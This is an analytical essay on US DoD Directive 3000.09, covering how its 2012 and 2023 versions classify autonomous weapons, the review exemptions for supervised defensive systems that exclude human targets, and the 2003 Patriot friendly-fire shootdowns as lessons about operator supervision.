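# Human targets in the exemptions and operator-selection rules of US DoD Directive 3000.09

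## What the directive is and how it sorts weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems," is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that carry out part or all of an attack without a person controlling each step. Issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023, it sets rules for designing, testing, buying and using such weapons and specifies which ones need the personal approval of top Pentagon officials. Much of the public argument about "killer robots" in the American military comes back to this directive, and people who cite it often get its contents wrong. It does not forbid weapons that select and attack people by themselves, but it treats human targets differently from objects, in ways that depend on the category of weapon.

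### An internal policy

A DoD directive is an order, approved by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense, that binds the armed services, the commands that run operations, the defense agencies and every other part of the department. It is not a statute, so the department's leaders can rewrite or cancel it without asking Congress.

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on November 21, 2012. An administrative change on May 8, 2017 updated office titles and references but did not change the rules. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the directive's replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change," as Breaking Defense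 (2023) reported. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, also concluded that the new version did not radically change the policy. This assessment is probably right, since the official responsible and a sharp critic share it, but some of the smaller wording changes matter a good deal for human targets.

The 2023 text is the latest confirmed version of the directive, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has replaced it as of December 2026. On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and called for a review every year. (The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense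 Primer* explains.) A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would guard against friendly fire and civilian harm under a hurried revision. His letter treated the 2023 text as current. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still described the update as pending in late July.

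### Three kinds of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, meaning who determines which individual target or specific target group the weapon is to engage.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A soldier who locks a Javelin missile onto a particular tank and fires has selected that tank. The missile then steers itself toward the tank and does not search for another. Under the 2023 definition, a semi-autonomous system may also find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in at the end, as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of target.

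Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the example of the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone. The Harpy can circle over a region for up to nine hours, searching for radio emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars. When it detects a match, it flies at the source and attacks. The people who launch it know what type of target it will hit and roughly where, but they do not choose the particular radar.

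An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Phalanx gun on American warships can work this way. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile by radar, classifies it as a threat and opens fire, while a sailor watches and can shut the gun down. The 2012 text used the term "human-supervised" instead.

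The directive's definition of autonomous weapons includes operator-supervised ones, because they can select and engage targets with no further input after activation. If the operator does nothing, a supervised autonomous weapon still attacks, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon does not, because nobody has selected a target. A sentry robot that chose which approaching soldiers to shoot would therefore be an autonomous weapon even if a guard sat beside it, ready to stop it.

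Neither self-navigation nor machine learning affects how the directive classifies a weapon. Allen cites a Pentagon plan to have hypersonic weapons optimize their own flight, which does not change their category because steering is different from selecting a target. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon that works without machine learning. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous when officials decide what approval it needs. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, as are some autonomous weapons used against objects, but an autonomous weapon meant to select people must go through that review.

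### The "human in the loop"

Neither version of the directive contains the phrase "in the loop," which means that a person must authorize each attack before a weapon carries it out. (A human "on the loop" watches and can call an attack off.) Many people, including some senior officers, have believed that American policy requires a human in the loop. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering drones, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop," citing existing department policy. No department policy contained such a requirement, and Allen replied in the CSIS commentary, "He is simply wrong." The error mattered for Pelini's work because the directive expressly exempts certain supervised defenses against drones, which are objects, from senior review. He believed that the policy forbade something it allows on the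 ordinary track.

Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, made the narrower claim that a person had to be part of any decision to have a lethal effect on another human being. He thought this was well within current policy. Murray was closer to the text than Pelini, since the directive's exemption for supervised defenses does not cover weapons that select people as targets. But those weapons then need approval from senior officials, who may grant it. More generally, Horowitz told reporters when the 2023 text came out that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense.

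Some people still hold this belief despite these corrections. In June 2026 an unnamed Defense Department official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." The official may have been describing what the military does rather than what the directive requires. Tan knows of no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the department has not explicitly denied doing so. Even if the military does always keep a human in the loop, the department could change that practice without amending the directive.

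### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires every weapon it covers, including the exempt ones, to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Neither version defines that phrase, even though the whole policy rests on it and the 2023 glossary defines terms such as "operating state" and "state transition matrix."

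The phrase is deliberately vague. Tan cites a 2016 statement in which the US Mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. A ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to react, while a commander planning to send an armed drone over a town may have hours, and a single fixed standard would probably be too strict for the crew or too lax for the commander. But the phrase sets no minimum for how much a person must decide before a machine kills someone.

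The wording also leaves open when the judgment has to happen. A commander who studies an area, concludes that only enemy fighters are in it and releases a weapon to find and attack targets there has exercised judgment over the use of force, even though the weapon selects each target. The 2023 text fits this reading somewhat better than the 2012 text. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters formal development, the reviewers must verify that its design allows human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon," words that the matching check in the 2012 text lacks.

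Some of the directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and geographic area that its commander and operator intend, or else break off or get further input from an operator. The requirement about area was added in 2023. The weapon's controls must make clear to trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. The services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment and follow the law of war. Engineers and testers can check most of these requirements, but meeting them doesn't show that a given weapon leaves enough of the decision to a human.

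### What the directive leaves out

The 2023 text does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (by laser or wire, for instance), mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The exclusion of unguided and manually guided munitions is unsurprising, because a person aims or steers them and they do not select targets themselves. The last exclusion is new in 2023 and could matter more, because software that only recommends targets to a person is arguably not a weapon system. Tan finds it unclear where the directive would place AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

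Mines are the oldest weapons that kill people whom no operator has chosen. A soldier buries an anti-personnel mine and leaves, and it explodes days or years later when someone steps on it or catches a tripwire, whether that person is an enemy soldier, a farmer or a child. This comes close to the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on what the weapon can do after activation without further intervention. A pressure plate arguably does not "select" anybody, since it reacts to weight and identifies nothing. Both versions of the directive avoid this question by excluding mines, but neither defines the word "mine." The missing definition may become a problem as mines get better sensors. If a munition waits in place, recognizes a walking person and then launches itself at that person, its developers could call it a mine or an autonomous weapon, and the label would determine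 whether the directive applies.

Separate rules cover American landmines. In December 2025 Hegseth revoked a 2022 policy that allowed anti-personnel mines only for the defense of the Korean Peninsula, and ordered a new policy without geographic limits. The United States has never joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines.

### Why a person is a different kind of target

People are harder to identify than most military objects. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, contrasts the open sky, where little can confuse a sensor, with a street in a city at war. A child crouching at the roadside might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from context and behavior. Ramos led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to place the enemy in the same location, Ramos authorized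 them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos argues from this that a human must keep the lethal decision in ground combat. The episode also counts against relying too much on human judgment, and Ramos grants that software comparing the sensor feeds might have flagged the contradictions.

A soldier's status as a lawful target can also change faster than a tank's, and better identification would not remove this difference. An enemy tank that is a lawful target now will usually still be one a minute later, but a soldier can surrender or collapse from a wound before a munition arrives. The strike could then be an unlawful killing even if the weapon had identified the soldier correctly.

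Two rules of the law of war apply here. The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The rule on persons hors de combat (French for "out of the fight") forbids attacks on anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Article 41 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the modern form of this protection. The United States signed but never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual also prohibits attacks on persons hors de combat, and the Hague Regulations of 1907, which bind the United States, already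 forbade killing an enemy who had laid down arms and surrendered.

The directive incorporates these rules only by reference. People who authorize or operate the weapons must comply with the law of war, and lawyers must review each weapon for consistency with it, but neither version uses the words "surrender" or "hors de combat". Someone or something still has to notice when a target becomes protected. An operator who selects a particular fighter can keep watching at least until firing. A weapon that selects people by itself would need sensors that can recognize raised hands or an unconscious body, or a supervisor who can see the person clearly and stop the attack in time.

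## The exemption for supervised defensive weapons

Some autonomous weapons exist because a person could not pick the targets fast enough. The directive exempts many of these from senior review, provided they defend something, an operator supervises them and they do not select people as targets. The 2012 version states this exemption in a single sentence, paragraph 4.c.(2). The 2023 version replaces it with two paragraphs. Paragraph 1.2.d.(2) keeps the old rule with some additions, while 1.2.d.(3) covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles and drops several of the old conditions.

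### Weapons that must fire within seconds

The Phalanx gun on a warship can hit an incoming missile only in the last mile or so of its flight. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that mile in about five seconds, and a supersonic one may need only two. If a sailor had to identify the missile on a radar screen and press a button to fire, the missile would often hit the ship before the gun fired.

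The Army has used a land version of the Phalanx to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells, which usually spend well under a minute in the air. Tank crews have even less time. The Trophy system, an Israeli design fitted to some American Abrams tanks, detects an approaching anti-tank rocket by radar and fires a burst of metal at it. A rocket-propelled grenade launched from 100 meters away arrives in less than a second, so nobody in the tank would have time to decide whether to intercept it.

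Large numbers of slower threats cause the same problem, because an operator who can handle two missiles at once may be unable to handle thirty. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which shoot down aircraft and missiles at longer range, often have a fully automated mode for massive salvos, according to Breaking Defense.

By 2012, the US military had operated the Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis for decades. The original exemption therefore mostly let the services keep buying and upgrading a kind of weapon they already had, without needing approval from three senior officials each time.

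### The conditions, one by one

In the table below, an installation is a base or similar site, and a platform is a vehicle, ship or aircraft that carries a weapon.

| Condition | 2012 text, 4.c.(2) | 2023 text, 1.2.d.(2) | 2023 text, 1.2.d.(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Human-supervised | Operator-supervised | Operator-supervised |
| Permitted targets | Any except humans | Materiel | Materiel |
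| Type of defense | Local | Local | Any "defending" |
| Type of attack | Time-critical or saturation | Time-critical or saturation | No condition |
| What the weapon defends | Crewed installations and platforms | Installations with personnel and platforms with people on board | Operationally deployed vehicles and vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous |
| Where the weapon is | On the platform, or in static defense of the installation | The same places, or elsewhere on a network | No condition |

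The operator of a supervised weapon need only be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, and the directive sets no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise. The crew using a system like Trophy cannot stop an individual interception, because it is over in a fraction of a second. They can only switch the system off beforehand, or after it has fired at the wrong thing. Such a system may still meet the definition of a supervised weapon if one stray burst counts as acceptable damage. But human supervision is then weakest against the fastest attacks, when automatic fire is most needed.

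The 2023 glossary does not define "local defense," "time-critical" or "saturation," so officials must rely on their ordinary meanings. Local defense presumably means protecting a place or vehicle and its immediate surroundings. A weapon that flew 50 miles to destroy enemy launchers would not qualify, even if destroying them kept a base safe. An attack is time-critical if it leaves too little time for a person to choose targets, and a saturation attack involves too many threats at once. The exemption covers either kind. The weapon must also be used to "intercept" an attempted attack, which suggests that the attack has already begun.

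The exemption excludes human targets even when a weapon meets every other condition. Suppose 200 enemy soldiers rush a small, occupied outpost from several sides. The attack is urgent, and there are too many attackers for the defenders to handle. A supervised gun that chose which soldiers to shoot would still fall outside the exemption, so the outpost could have one only if senior officials had approved it or the Deputy Secretary had waived the review.

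### Why the exemption leaves people out

Neither version of the directive gives a reason for the exclusion, and the drafters have said little about it in public. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, led the working group that drafted the 2012 text. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a commentary on the revised directive, Scharre (2023) writes that supervised weapons may target objects such as aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles, "but not people." He does not explain there why the drafters excluded people.

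The most likely explanation for excluding human targets is that people on foot rarely attack fast enough to require automatic fire. A person sprinting across 300 meters of open ground takes most of a minute, which gives a guard time to look and decide. People are also harder to identify than an object flying toward a ship at 300 meters per second, which is almost certainly a missile.

This explanation does not fit every case. A suicide bomber twenty meters from a gate leaves a guard about as little time as a missile does, and the attack on the outpost would overwhelm its defenders. If the drafters had cared only about speed, they could have relied on the time-critical condition without restricting the type of target. They also excluded human targets, probably because they thought a machine's choice to target a person deserved closer review even when the need was urgent.

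Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, concedes that an exception for defense against materiel "may be legitimate." It objects that the directive distinguishes people from objects mainly by loosening the rules for weapons used against objects, while weapons that target people can still be approved after review. This is an accurate account of how the exemption works, although Human Rights Watch mistakenly describes the exempt weapons as semi-autonomous when they are operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

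### From "humans" to "materiel"

The 2012 text let supervised weapons select and engage targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets," while the 2023 text lets them select and engage "materiel targets." Scharre treats this as a simplification and writes that "the substance remains the same," because materiel is the military's word for equipment as opposed to people. The 2012 text already used "materiel targets" in its exemption for non-lethal force, so the revision also made the two exemptions consistent.

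Scharre is probably right about the intent, though the two phrases do not have quite the same scope. The old wording allowed every target except a human being, while the new wording allows only materiel, a term the directive takes from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, where it means the items needed to equip, operate, maintain and support military activities. A civilian truck packed with explosives was clearly a permitted target under the old wording and fits the new wording slightly awkwardly, though it is hard to believe that anyone meant to exclude it. A tank counts as materiel even when it has a crew inside who may die.

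The revision also changed the sentence around the phrase, which may have helped readers more. The 2012 paragraph said that supervised weapons "may be used" against targets other than humans, which sounds like a ban on using them against humans. Only the next paragraph, 4.d, made clear that weapons outside the exemptions needed approval from senior officials. The 2023 text lists weapons that "do not require the senior review," so the exclusion of human targets is easier to recognize as a rule about who must approve a weapon. The old wording may have contributed to the mistaken belief in a ban, which Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, found inside and outside the department.

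But the 2023 wording makes the special treatment of human targets easier to miss. The 2012 exemption mentioned humans explicitly, while a reader of the 2023 rules on senior review has to notice the word "materiel" and know that it excludes people.

### Defense over a network

The 2012 exemption covered the static defense of crewed installations and the "onboard" defense of crewed platforms. Scharre reads this as a requirement that the weapon be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text removed that requirement. Under the exemption, a launcher several miles from a base can now defend the base with its operator connected only by data link, and a ship can rely on weapons carried by other vessels.

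There are good military reasons for this, since dispersed launchers are harder to destroy and one placed nearer the enemy's line of approach may get an earlier shot. But the operator can now stop the weapon only if the link works. By Breaking Defense's interpretation, a networked weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody is on site to supervise it. According to the article, this could save lives if an enemy jams American networks before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

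The 2023 text does not say this, and its glossary supports an argument against it. An operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that operators can end an engagement "including in the event of a weapon system failure," and the glossary lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of failure. A weapon that nobody could stop once its link was jammed arguably would not count as operator-supervised, and so would lose the exemption. A program office could reply that the design gives operators this ability and that the enemy has taken it away. The directive does not settle the question, and it would be useful to add a sentence stating what a supervised weapon must do when its operators can no longer supervise it.

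### The defense of vehicles without crews

Paragraph 1.2.d.(3), which had no counterpart in the 2012 directive, exempts operator-supervised weapons that select and engage materiel targets to defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels." Under the 2012 text, putting a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed ship required senior approval. Scharre notes that the Pentagon can now do this without special approval.

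Scharre also finds it interesting that the new paragraph does not repeat the conditions about local defense and time-critical or saturation attacks. A weapon protecting a ship with 300 sailors aboard is exempt only if it provides local defense against a time-critical or saturation attack, while a weapon protecting an uncrewed boat does not have to meet either condition, even though losing the boat would cost only money. The directive does not explain the difference. The omission may be deliberate, or the drafters may have thought that "defending" already implied the missing conditions.

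Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work." Kallenborn argued that in enemy territory, almost any weapon could count as defending the machine that carries it. Kallenborn gave the example of Spot, a four-legged robot. If Spot were carrying supplies, it might come under attack, so the military could give it an autonomous cannon for self-defense without senior approval. If the robot then wandered near a formation of enemy tanks, it could fight them, so long as it did not target humans.

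Some of the remaining conditions limit this. An operator would have to be able to stop the cannon, and the weapon would have to keep its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. The exemption also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. If planners bought armed robot dogs to hunt tanks, they could not honestly describe the purpose as defending the robots. Kallenborn's objection still has force, because a robot needs defending once it goes somewhere dangerous, and a commander decides where it goes. Under the 2012 text, officials would have had to consider that problem before anyone built the weapon, but a program office can now decide by itself that the cannon is defensive.

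DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* reports that Horowitz described the 2023 revision as "clarifications and refinements." That is fair for the document as a whole, but it understates the change for defensive weapons, because networked defenses and the defenses of uncrewed vehicles can now skip a review that the 2012 text required. Neither of these additions to the exemption changed anything for weapons that select people.

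### Non-lethal, non-kinetic force

Both texts separately exempt autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. In military usage, kinetic force means physically striking something, as a bullet or a blast does. The typical exempt weapon is a jammer that finds an enemy radar and drowns out its signal. The 2012 text gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example, but the 2023 text dropped the example.

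This exemption does not require an operator to supervise the weapon or the weapon to defend anything. An autonomous jammer could fly into enemy airspace and pick radars to jam without senior review. The drafters presumably accepted this because the effects of a mistake with a jammer are usually temporary and seldom kill anyone.

The force must be both non-lethal and non-kinetic, and the target must be materiel, not a person. Even a non-lethal weapon therefore needs senior review if it selects human targets by itself. A gun that fired rubber bullets at people would not qualify for the exemption, because its force is kinetic and its targets are human. The Pentagon has developed a heat ray, the Active Denial System, which uses millimeter waves to cause a burning sensation on the skin and drive people back. Its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic, but a version that chose its own human targets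 would still need senior review.

### One gun under both texts

Suppose an overseas base with several hundred troops installs an automatic gun. The gun has radar, cameras and software that can recognize drones and people, and an operator in a nearby control room can stop it at any time. Whether the gun needs senior review depends on how the military intends to use it.

(a) *The gun shoots incoming drones.* It selects each drone by itself as the drone dives toward the base. This is exempt under both texts because the gun is supervised, the base has people in it, the attack is urgent and the targets are objects. A drone that hovers and takes photographs is a harder case because it is not obviously attempting an attack. To stop such drones without senior review, the operator could select each one, or the base could use a jammer.

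(b) *The gun also fires on people who cross the wire.* If the software chooses which intruders to shoot, the gun needs senior review under both texts, even if the operator can stop it and it still shoots drones as well. A software update that added this function to the same hardware would be enough to require review, since the 2023 text expressly covers modifications of existing weapons. Under both texts, commanders who run operations also may not use or modify weapons in ways that fall outside the exemptions without specific approval, so a base commander could not switch the function on during an attack without that approval.

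(c) *The base moves the gun to a patrol robot, where it shoots only drones that attack the robot.* The 2012 text required senior review for this because the robot has no crew, so it was not a "manned" platform, and the gun was no longer part of the base's static defense. Under the 2023 text, paragraph 1.2.d.(3) exempts the gun if the robot is operationally deployed and an operator can still intervene.

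(d) *The gun fires on people, but only when an operator picks each one.* The gun is then a semi-autonomous weapon, even if its software finds and tracks people for the operator. Both texts exempt semi-autonomous weapons whatever their targets are.

A base would probably want one gun for both (a) and (d), which would select drones by itself but fire on people only when an operator selected them. The 2012 text exempted each use, and nothing in it suggested that combining them changed the result. The 2023 text is less clear. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they are "without any modes of operation" in which they are meant to function autonomously, and this gun has such a mode for drones. The exemption for supervised defenses covers the gun's use against drones but not against people. Read literally, the 2023 text therefore requires senior review for the combined gun, although it would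 not for either function alone. The directive's flow chart supports this reading because it includes the question of whether the weapon is an "anti-materiel system," and the combined gun is only partly one.

An official might answer that the only autonomous mode is exempt and that the review exists to examine autonomous modes. This is the more sensible reading, since Patriot and Aegis also combine different modes. But a program manager would be wise to ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 text created partly to advise on whether a weapon needs review.

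For any of these uses, the 2023 text calls for a written record of the decision that a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to a new box to check in the buying process, which previously had no step that required anyone to ask whether a weapon was exempt. The record makes it less likely that version (b) gets through the process by accident. The record does not have to be public, so outsiders cannot check how officials have interpreted a word like "defending."

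### The counter-drone push of 2026

Defense against drones is now an obvious use for the exemption. Defense Secretary Hegseth has called small uncrewed systems "the defining threat of our time," and the department has issued several orders to speed up its response. On December 8, 2025, Hegseth signed counter-drone guidance for the American homeland that replaced about ten older memoranda. The Department of War's fact sheet on the guidance, *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, emphasizes that commanders have discretion to defend their airspace against drones of every kind.

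A five-page memorandum of September 28, 2026 requires officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone weapons as operational risks, Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a summary of the department's announcement, lists four barriers that the memorandum addresses: permission to connect systems to military networks, access to radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. A corrected version issued on November 5 mainly removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to help with legal reviews, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

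The four barriers Hegseth lists do not include senior review under Directive 3000.09, and none of these accounts mentions the directive. The guidance thus does not seem to rely openly on the exemption, but it may still benefit from it. Neither a supervised gun that intercepts attacking drones nor a weapon whose operator selects each drone ever needed senior review, so Hegseth had little reason to list that review as an obstacle.

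The memorandum does affect the checks that exempt weapons still face. Because these weapons skip senior review, their safety depends on testing, safety reviews and legal reviews. The services may no longer repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Both rules are reasonable for a weapon that has already worked well elsewhere, but 10 days is a short time to examine how a new autonomous gun's software might mistake something else for a drone.

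It is unclear whether any counter-drone legislation of 2026 relies on the exemption, though separate bills on autonomous weapons would copy the directive's exemptions into law. The September memorandum left in place existing rules on the operational use of counter-drone weapons, including those under section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the protection of certain military sites from drones. No published account of the guidance describes the faster approvals as extending to weapons that select people as targets.

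## Objects as targets when people are inside or nearby

The exemption for supervised defensive weapons depends on what a weapon selects as a target, but an attack on an object can still kill people. A helicopter carries a crew, a boat in a harbor has other boats around it, and a radar track that resembles a missile may be a friendly jet. A weapon intended for use against materiel stays exempt in all these cases.

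### Whether materiel includes crewed vehicles

The Pentagon's dictionary defines materiel by its military use, so an object can count as materiel whether or not anyone is inside. Older editions gave ships, tanks and aircraft as examples, which all normally carry people. An enemy fighter jet, patrol boat or army truck is therefore materiel even with its crew aboard. The history of the exemption supports this reading, since the drafters wanted to cover Patriot and Aegis, which can shoot down crewed aircraft.

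Civilian vehicles are harder to place. A fishing boat is not military equipment, though it arguably becomes materiel when attackers load it with explosives. A fishing boat that merely drifts too close to a warship is not materiel on any sensible reading. But the exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, so a gun that sinks the wrong boat by mistake does not lose its exempt status. (Bills introduced in 2026 propose a statutory definition of a materiel target and a rule for populated areas.)

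The 2012 text excluded "selecting humans as targets," but a weapon that selects a crewed boat probably does not also select the people aboard. The 2012 glossary defines target selection as the determination that a target is to be engaged, and the weapon makes that determination about the boat. It would attack the same boat if someone were steering it by remote control. Whoever programs a gun to sink small attack boats knows that most of them have crews. If that knowledge made the crews targets, the exemption would not have covered a ship's automatic defenses against crewed aircraft, and the drafters almost certainly meant to cover those.

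Targeting a vehicle is harder to distinguish from targeting the people on it when the vehicle is small. If a fighter rides a motorcycle toward the gate of a base, software that recognizes motorcycles has selected a piece of equipment, but the gun fires at the middle of a shape that is mostly rider. A reasonable test would be whether the weapon would attack the same vehicle if it were empty, and whether it would stop once the people got off. A gun that kept tracking the rider after a fall would be selecting a person. Neither version of the directive contains such a test, so officials would have to work it out for themselves.

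### Crews, bystanders and mistaken targets

Enemy soldiers are lawful targets whether in a vehicle or on foot, so the law of war generally permits an attack that kills the crew of an attacking aircraft. The directive has no special rule for crews, but its general duties to follow the law of war and conduct legal reviews still apply to exempt weapons. These duties matter most when someone aboard has legal protection, such as a prisoner on a transport plane, a civilian the attackers have forced to drive, or a crew trying to surrender.

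Bystanders have more protection, at least in law. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and requires feasible precautions to reduce that harm. These rules affect automatic guns. Most rounds that a Phalanx fires at a mortar shell miss, and over a town they would land on houses, so the Army's land version fires rounds that explode in the air. At sea the danger is mostly to other ships. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse radar, and several rounds hit the battleship USS Missouri, killing no one.

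The directive's definition of "unintended engagement" includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, and designers must reduce the risk of such engagements to "acceptable levels." The 2023 revision added a requirement that reviewers verify, before a weapon enters formal development, that its design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets." This check is part of senior review, so it does not apply to exempt weapons, and the same revision exempted more weapons from that review.

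A weapon may also attack something that was never meant to be a target. The law of war requires a weapon's users to do what is feasible to verify a target, although a reasonable mistake is generally not a violation. That law mostly governs how a force treats its enemies and civilians, so it has little bearing on attacks that hit friendly troops. Friendly troops are protected mainly by the directive's requirements for realistic testing, trained operators and controls that operators can understand, all of which apply to exempt weapons. Patriot's record in Iraq gives some idea of how well such protections work, although the events came nine years before the directive.

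### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Army Patriot system's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each shot. In its automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the mode suited Safeguard but not the lower, busier airspace where Patriot operates. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using the automatic mode. The guidance changed after crews used that mode in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to take part in each step.

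The first shootdown of the 2003 war happened in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23. A British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent to base. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the summary of the British inquiry, a Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The battery sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and received no reply. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in what they believed was self-defense, killing both men in the Tornado.

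The British board found many contributing causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed without its crew knowing, most likely because it lost power. The battery could send encrypted identification requests but lacked the codes for a simpler backup method. Patriot's software used criteria for anti-radiation missiles that covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the descending jet met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had only a radio relay through a neighboring unit and could not see the wider airspace. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

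US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. The British board also found that the crew had complied with the rules, but it thought the rules were too weak to keep a friendly aircraft from being mistaken for a missile.

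On April 2 a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Accounts of the case differ. According to a Central Command summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command center, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile, and decided it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the command center ordered two missiles launched.

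In Hawley's account, commanders had put Patriot launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown so that someone would take a second look before any shot, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Nobody at the command center meant to fire yet, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's jet instead.

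These accounts may describe the same order, which the officer meant as preparation but the official summary described as a command to launch. The accounts also differ on whether the batteries had misread the jet itself or a false track near it. Hawley's version explains more, since the Central Command summary did not explain how several operators could mistake a plane for a much faster missile. But Hawley wrote 14 years later and had warned the Army against the automatic mode since the early 1990s, so his account should be read with some caution.

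### What the supervisors could see

In both cases, operators relied on the system whose mistake they needed to catch. The Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile and had little other information to check it against. In the F/A-18 case, agreement between batteries gave operators confidence, but if radar interference caused the false track, two Patriot radars may not have provided independent evidence. An operator who can stop a weapon but has no separate way to identify the target can do little to prevent this kind of error.

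The time available also matters, though perhaps less than one would expect. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, while a sailor may have five seconds or less as a Phalanx fires. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, so the mistake got through even though a person took the final step. Supervisors of faster weapons are unlikely to do better unless those weapons make fewer errors.

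Long waits make supervision even harder. An Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's answer is that people are poor at monitoring a system that almost always works, and training only partly helps. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question Patriot's classifications and added oversight of firing decisions. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when operators faced situations they had not trained for.

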